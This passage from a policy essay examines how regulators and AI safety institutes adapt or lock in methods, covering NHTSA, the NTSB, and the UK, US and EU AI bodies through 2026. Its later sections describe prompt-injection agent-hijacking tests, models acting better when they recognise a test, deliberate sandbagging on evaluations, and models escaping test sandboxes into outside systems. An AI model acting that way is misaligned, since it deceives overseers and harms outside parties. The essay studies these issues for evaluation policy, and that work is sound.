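They might still disagree about why NHTSA is asking. A presidential order from January 2025 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal for each new one. Consumer Reports objects that this rewards an agency for removing rules without equally pressing it to find out what safety would be lost. An expensive rule can therefore look obsolete merely because it is expensive. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to justify each removal with analysis as careful as a new rule would need. A quota could also slow modernisation if replacing an old test with a better one counts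 as issuing a new rule.

A quota also makes easy repeals attractive. According to the law firm Covington (2026), NHTSA issued 14 deregulatory rules on 3 June 2026, all of which count under the order. NHTSA had proposed them in 2025, before it asked for examples of vestigial rules, and they removed old text that updated standards had already replaced. One of them, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026), concerns a roof-strength standard that already had an upgraded successor. These repeals are useful, but they don't show whether the agency can give up an approach it still uses.

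A more ambitious proposal from later that month would drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but would still require them to stop within the same distance. Removing an outdated design rule while keeping the safety requirement it served is a better model for modernisation than counting repeals.

NHTSA's request for comments on vestigial rules drew nearly forty responses. That is little evidence on a large body of standards, and much of it comes from companies with money at stake. NHTSA set no date for a second round. A bill before Congress in mid-2026 would make the agency review its vehicle standards every four years and identify possible reforms. McCray and colleagues' survey suggests that the bill's effect, if it passes, will depend on whether anyone pays for new evidence and whether outsiders can enforce the deadline.

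### How often do agencies die?

Closing a whole agency is the most drastic way to move money and staff away from an old approach. Two well-known counts differ on how often this happens in the United States. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) followed 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85%) still existed fifty years later, a rate of roughly one closure a year for every 300 organisations. David Lewis, in a 2002 article on agency termination, studied agencies created after 1946 and found that 62% had closed by 1997.

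Both counts may be right, because Kaufman began with organisations that already existed in 1923, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation. If many new agencies close within their first few years and the survivors rarely close after that, a survey of established ones will find few deaths. The two also defined death differently. Kaufman counted an organisation as alive even if it had moved or changed its name and its work, as long as it remained a distinct unit.

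Neither count measures lock-in, because an agency can last a century by changing its methods, and an old method can stay in use after the agency that used it has closed. Lewis found that changes in political control were a major cause of closures, so many agencies probably closed because they had lost political support, regardless of how good their technical approach was.

The date an agency closes may reveal little about when its work was reallocated, as the US Bureau of Mines shows. Yackee and Yackee report that the bureau proposed dozens of rules between 1970 and 1972, after an explosion killed 78 coal miners and Congress demanded stricter safety standards. Congress still doubted that the bureau could regulate mines properly, so in 1973 the government moved its safety work to a new agency. The bureau continued, mainly as a research body, until Congress abolished it in 1995, 22 years after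 the important reallocation. Closing an agency is a poor way to end lock-in if the obsolete method is only part of what the agency knows. When the bureau closed, an official warned that the country would lose its research on restoring mined land.

### Programme managers with the power to stop

Research funders can move money without closing anything. ARPA-E, the American energy-research funder, lets its programme directors alter or end projects already under way. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's internal records and found that directors regularly changed projects' milestones, budgets and end dates, and stopped some projects early.

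This arrangement should reduce escalation, because a director can respond to bad news in small steps instead of waiting for one embarrassing decision at the end. But a changed milestone may mean either that the director has learned something or that the director lowered a target the project had missed, which stopping points set in advance are supposed to prevent. Goldstein and Kearney's records are good evidence that managers use these powers, but much weaker evidence that the powers improve research, because ARPA-E has no similar group of projects that managers had to leave alone.

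ARPA-E's programme directors also serve renewable three-year terms. A successor has no personal stake in the old projects and should find it easier to end the bad ones. The best support for this idea still comes from the California banks that recognised more bad loans after their senior managers changed. Nobody can test it using ARPA-E's own record, because the agency has no permanent programme directors for comparison.

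Short terms may also make directors less willing to start something slow, like the new method in the earlier example that took four years to pull ahead. Renewing some terms would help, but only if directors knew early on that renewal was likely.

Short terms also reduce expertise. If every director leaves after three years and departures are evenly spread, the average director has been in the job for a year and a half. That may be enough in a fast-moving field where new recruits bring recent knowledge, but it would be dangerous for inspectors, who may need years to learn how a complicated machine fails. A safety agency could reasonably limit the terms of people who choose research projects and keep its inspectors permanently, as long as new directors also get advice from outside the permanent staff.

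### Separate accident investigators

After an accident, a regulator that approved the design has a reason to blame something else, but a separate investigator does not. This is the main argument for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. In 1974 cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight. Critics accused the manufacturer, the White House and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, of resisting the board's earlier recommendations for fixing the problem. Congress then made the board independent. FAA staff can still help with an investigation, but they take no part in deciding the probable cause.

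McCray and colleagues found a similar separation in all five of their examples of planned adaptation. The people who judged the evidence worked somewhat separately from those who decided whether to change the policy. This makes it harder for officials to slant the science to fit a decision they have already made. But McCray and colleagues didn't check how often agencies with the same separation failed to adapt, so the pattern is only suggestive evidence that separation helps.

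The old system for monitoring medicines relied on doctors, not independent investigators, to report side effects. A busy doctor first had to suspect that a drug was causing harm, which often meant doubting a treatment he or she had chosen, and then find time to file a report. In 2006 a panel of medical experts proposed a full review of each new drug after five years on the market. The panel wanted a separate safety office to share the decision with the office that had approved the drug.

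By the time of McCray and colleagues' survey, the NTSB had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the organisations responsible had carried out more than 80% of them. This rate doesn't measure how much safety improved, because a minor change to a manual counts as much as a redesigned door, and the board has a reason to recommend things that others are likely to accept. The rate also doesn't show what would have happened if the board had stayed inside the department.

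Even an independent board can only make recommendations, and the NTSB called for vehicle-to-vehicle radio for decades without getting a mandate. In March 2026 it reported on two fatal crashes in which drivers had relied too much on partly automated cars, and recommended that NHTSA regulate such systems. According to Covington, NHTSA had not responded by the middle of the year. The board relies mainly on publicity, including a list of its most wanted safety improvements, and publicity works best when the public is already worried.

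An investigator can also push a regulator in the wrong direction. Investigators see the crashes that a new device might have prevented, but not the many journeys on which it would have made no difference or given a false alarm. They also don't pay for what they recommend. A regulator that adopted every recommendation might have a costly rule for each memorable accident. McCray and colleagues note that the NTSB also studies near misses and keeps a database of air accidents to find patterns that a single crash would not reveal. This reduces the problem, but the regulator still has to weigh the cost, so it needs enough experts of its own to disagree with the investigator for good reasons.

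## AI safety institutes from 2023 to 2026

Like the NTSB, the first AI safety institutes can advise but can't make rules. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around an international summit at Bletchley Park. The European Commission set up its AI Office, which does have legal powers, in early 2024. All three are too new to have defended an obsolete method for decades, but the systems they test change within months, and some of the tests, legal thresholds and standards chosen since 2023 could be hard to drop later.

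### Three bodies in late 2026

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a minister. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them, but it can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

The American body is part of NIST, which also wrote the password guideline. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". It also depends on voluntary agreements with developers. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million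 (£60 million). In October 2026 the UK government promised its institute another £120 million, or $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which is about 16 times the American centre's annual budget.

Congress may raise the American figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. A House committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

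The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials. The Act gave the Commission enforcement powers over these models from August 2026. Officials can demand documents, test a model through an online connection or its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. They can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

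Pay affects which tests these bodies can run, because people who can build new ones can earn far more at an AI company. In 2025 the UK institute advertised packages of up to about £145,000 for senior technical staff, about half of which was an allowance on top of the normal civil-service salary. The maximum for most US federal salaries is a little below $200,000. Obernolte's bill would let the US centre hire "critical technical experts" but cap their number, and he withdrew an amendment that would have removed the cap. The EU AI Office has recruited technology specialists on contracts that EU staff rules limit to six years. An institute that can't recruit has to keep using tests its current staff understand or use tests made by outsiders.

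### From questions to agents

Testers can check whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon by asking it expert questions and marking the answers. This measures knowledge, which mattered most when people used models mainly by chatting with them. An AI agent can also run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, sometimes for hours, so testers have to give it a task and a computer to work on.

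Within six months of its launch, the UK institute was testing models both with questions and with tasks they carried out as agents. In a May 2024 update, it reported that models answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Working as agents, two of the models could finish short software tasks, but none could carry out a longer plan. That month the institute released Inspect, free software that runs both kinds of test. In November 2024 it and the American institute published joint results from pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In many of those tests, the model worked as an agent on hacking and programming tasks.

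The change therefore took about a year, compared with at least seven years for the aviation committee's standard. It came in time for the UK institute to measure an improvement in models' hacking ability that written questions alone would have missed. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

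In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported on tests of agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The strongest existing attack in one public test succeeded 11% of the time against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then wrote new attacks aimed at that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. An agency whose standard specified only the older attacks would have certified the agent as fairly safe.

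But this record shows only that young institutes can add methods quickly. Both were still growing, so neither had to close a laboratory or dismiss people to make room for agent tests, and the UK institute kept its written questions. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, again with new money. Nobody has yet seen how the institute behaves when it must give up a method that its own staff built and still believe in.

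### New names and new governments

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems, and that autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

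These changes differ from the move to agents because no discovery about models or tests prompted them. Nobody had shown that biased models had stopped doing harm, or that the methods for finding bias had failed. If work on bias was worth doing in 2024, dropping it in 2025 was premature. Britain probably lost little, though, because its institute had concentrated on serious misuse and loss of control from the beginning, as its chair said when the name changed. The institute also continued some research on AI's effects on society, including large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which it published in *Science*.

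In the United States, assessing Chinese models suited the new administration's politics, but it was also useful because American companies were adopting them. A political decision can direct testers towards a real problem or away from one, so the motive behind a change doesn't show whether the change was good.

In April 2026, a new director took over the American centre and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think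 a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but neither would make the centre's tests more accurate.

### Counting computation

Most lawmakers chose which models deserved extra scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them. Researchers estimate this amount as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

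Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks, and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and a Democratic colleague have drafted a federal bill that would override many state AI laws.

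The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four to five times a year. At that rate, the tenfold difference between the European and American figures represents only about a year and a half of growth.

A threshold on training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now improve models so much after the first and largest stage of training. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Its first stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 used. DeepSeek reported that V3 solved 39% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 23% for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek then trained V3 by trial and error to write out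 long reasoning before answering, and the resulting model, R1, solved 80%.

European and Californian law both count this later training, which added little to the total, but not the computation a model uses when it answers. Each token V3 or R1 generates takes about two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ in total. An answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10¹³ operations, and one that includes 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, and a user can also run the model many times and keep the best attempt, but none of this added computation changes the model's legal status.

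Training has also become more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, performance that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when negotiators agreed the AI Act, would take only about 4.4 × 10²³ in December 2026. Meanwhile, richer companies train models far above the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, so the Act covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025.

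Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds were only meant as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. If the filter catches some harmless models, their developers have to do extra paperwork, and later tests can sort those models out. But this defense doesn't address capable models below the threshold, and a developer might deliberately stay below it by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer.

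European lawmakers expected some of this, so they let the Commission change the threshold without a new Act and designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, though legislators would still have to adopt them. These forms of planned adaptation make the thresholds less likely to become fixed than most numbers in a statute. But companies will have built their compliance around 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and a company whose model is just below the threshold would have reason to oppose lowering it.

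### How fast a test wears out

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam to stay hard after models had mastered older tests. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues, reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Fable.

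The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Fable could use tools and the models of early 2025 worked without them, but the best score rose an average of three percentage points a month over 22 months. Federal rules often take over a year to finish, so a rule based on this exam could have been out of date before it took effect.

Some of the remaining questions may be unanswerable. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. If so, someone who answered all of those questions correctly would score little more than 70% on them. The exam's makers have since released a checked version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. It was already becoming too easy by October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

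Tests can also become obsolete because their questions leak into the text that models learn from. NIST tries to prevent this by keeping its questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a system launched in July that grades models on data found nowhere else. Secrecy should stop models from memorising the answers, but a private test can still become too easy as models improve. The UK institute's 600 questions were also private, and models matched experts on them in May 2024.

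Writing new tests is expensive for a centre with $10 million a year, and companies have offered to help. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, which tests the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first test from Scale's partnership with the American centre. The arrangement saves public money and draws on experts. But Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. A model's developer could therefore have a large stake in the firm that writes the government's test.

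An old test can still be useful after the best models pass it. The UK institute used hacking tests to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such comparisons require scores for older and newer models on the same tests. An institute that discarded every test as soon as the leading model passed it could not track how quickly dangerous skills spread to models that no company controls.

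### Tests that a model can see through

Hacking tests commonly assume that a model stays inside the computer system the testers have built for it. In 2026, Claude models got out and broke into outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. A faulty test can now harm outsiders, unlike a test made up of exam questions.

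Testers could make tests safer by cutting every connection to the outside world, but this can also make the tests less informative. A real hacker has the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A sealed-off system is also easier to recognise as a test.

A model may behave better when it believes it is being tested, as Anthropic found when it suppressed that belief in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If a later version recognises 99%, they will measure 0.1% and may conclude that the model has improved twentyfold, although it is just as dangerous in use.

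A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK institute and elsewhere, describes a contest in which one team trained some models to perform badly on certain tests on purpose. A second team tried to identify these models but could not do so reliably. Studying the answers alone failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. A little extra training on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which caused false alarms.

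Planting known faults like this is a good way for a safety agency to examine its own methods. The institute published the result even though it was discouraging for most of the methods. The method that worked best requires enough access to train the model, which a company may not grant even if it lets an institute question the model before release.

### Standards due by 31 January 2027

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to set up four layers of control over their most advanced models:

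- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it enters outside systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

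The AI labs agreed the dates on 3 December. Each lab is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

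This leaves 59 days to write standards for systems that nobody fully understands. The dates also fall in an awkward order, so a company may hire an auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, and its board committee may review compliance before the company has had time to comply. Speed has some advantages, since several models had already entered outside systems and the usual committees take years. A rough standard in January could prevent more harm than a careful one in 2030, if the companies treat it as a draft.

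It is uncertain whether they will. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms like hers, but the gap she describes is real. Without these definitions, a firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, and two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny.

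Her proposals, such as minimum qualifications and defined criteria, would make audits more trustworthy but could also make them as hard to change as the Common Criteria evaluations were. AI auditors will write checklists from the first standards they receive, and companies will build records to satisfy those checklists. The signatories also agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The hurried text of January 2027 would then be an obvious starting point.

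Whether the standards become obsolete depends largely on whether they prescribe methods or results. A requirement to run every hacking test on a disconnected machine would be obsolete if testers found a safer way to give models realistic internet access. A requirement to show that no model can reach a real system without permission would still apply, though it would need auditors who could judge the evidence. Differences between the six companies might also be useful for a while, because people could compare the results before settling on one approach. The administration has not yet said how it will check what the companies do.

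Britain is about to produce standards as well. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that the AI Security Institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until now the institute could change its own tests without asking anyone. If other governments adopt its standards, it will need their agreement to revise them.

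### Would an institute notice that a method had failed?

Several features seemed to help other organisations change course, though the evidence for most was only suggestive. The table shows the extent to which each body has these features.

| Feature | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change its methods without a new law | Yes | Yes | Partly, through guidance and the code of practice |
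| Separate people judge the evidence | No, it belongs to a ministry | No, and it reportedly now answers informally to the White House | Partly, through an independent scientific panel |
| Has a legal duty to review its approach on a schedule | No | No | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Publishes its results | Often | It stopped in 2026 | Mainly guidance so far |

The UK institute does best on publication. In November 2026 its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems."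 Few safety agencies have described the limitations of their own field so plainly, though NIST was similarly frank about its password estimates.

But the prime minister had asked the institute to publish the letter, which supported a policy he was announcing that day. An institute inside a ministry may find it harder to publish inconvenient conclusions. The EU's arrangement is better in this respect, at least on paper, because its scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, including one below the computing threshold. The Office would then have to decide what to do, knowing that outside experts had raised the problem.

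Changes of leadership should help people admit old mistakes, as they seemed to at the Californian banks, but the American centre has changed leaders too often. A director who stays for three months hardly has time to learn which tests are failing, let alone replace them, and the remaining staff have little reason to start long projects. The UK institute has had more continuity. In September 2026 Jade Leung, formerly its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leaders promoted from within know the work well, but they also chose much of it, so the institute may need outsiders to question it.

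None of the three institutes is known to set in advance a date or result at which it would abandon a type of test, though this would be easy to do. An institute could decide, for example, to stop relying on a test of dangerous knowledge once three leading models scored above 90%, and to keep it only for measuring how far open models lag behind the leading ones. It could also drop a behavioural test from its safety judgements if models recognised it as a test more than half the time.

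### Flexible or weak?

The argument for giving an institute no power to make rules is that it then has no rules to repeal when the technology changes. When AI agents arrived, the British and American institutes could change their tests without a public consultation, and no company could sue them over the change. A body whose tests decided whether a product could go on sale would have to treat every company alike and defend its judgements in court. It would probably build up binding precedents, as the Orange Book's evaluators did.

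But the institutes can test only what companies choose to show them. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not given the UK institute access to models before release, despite a public promise at Bletchley Park. In August 2025 *Time* reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. Access has improved since 2023, and companies have reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing, but they may become less willing when a finding would delay an expensive launch. An institute that fears losing access may also choose gentler tests, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because institutes don't publish lists of the tests they decided not to run.

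The American centre's troubles in 2026 came from a different weakness, which was how little protection it had in statute. Ministers or presidents can redirect an institute in that position as easily as it can redirect itself. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, while the government removed one director, lost another and left the centre with a budget that its supporters in Congress consider too small. The bill in Congress would help, though a detailed list of duties could later keep the centre working on the problems of 2026.

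The power to gather evidence is separate from the power to make rules, though much of this argument combines them. The NTSB, for example, can subpoena evidence but has no rules to repeal. A right to examine models would similarly let an institute train a model to look for hidden abilities, even if the developer objected, without fixing any test in law. The EU AI Office already has a broad right of this kind, since the Act doesn't limit officials to one means of access. Legal power also doesn't always slow an agency down. The FDA has far more of it than any AI institute, and it adapted to learning software sooner than the aviation committee, which has none.

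If access were compulsory, companies might have lawyers deal with the institute instead of the engineers who do so now, and share only what the law required. The institute would also need staff able to use what it obtained. At its present budget, the American centre could probably examine only a few models thoroughly, even if every company had to grant it access.
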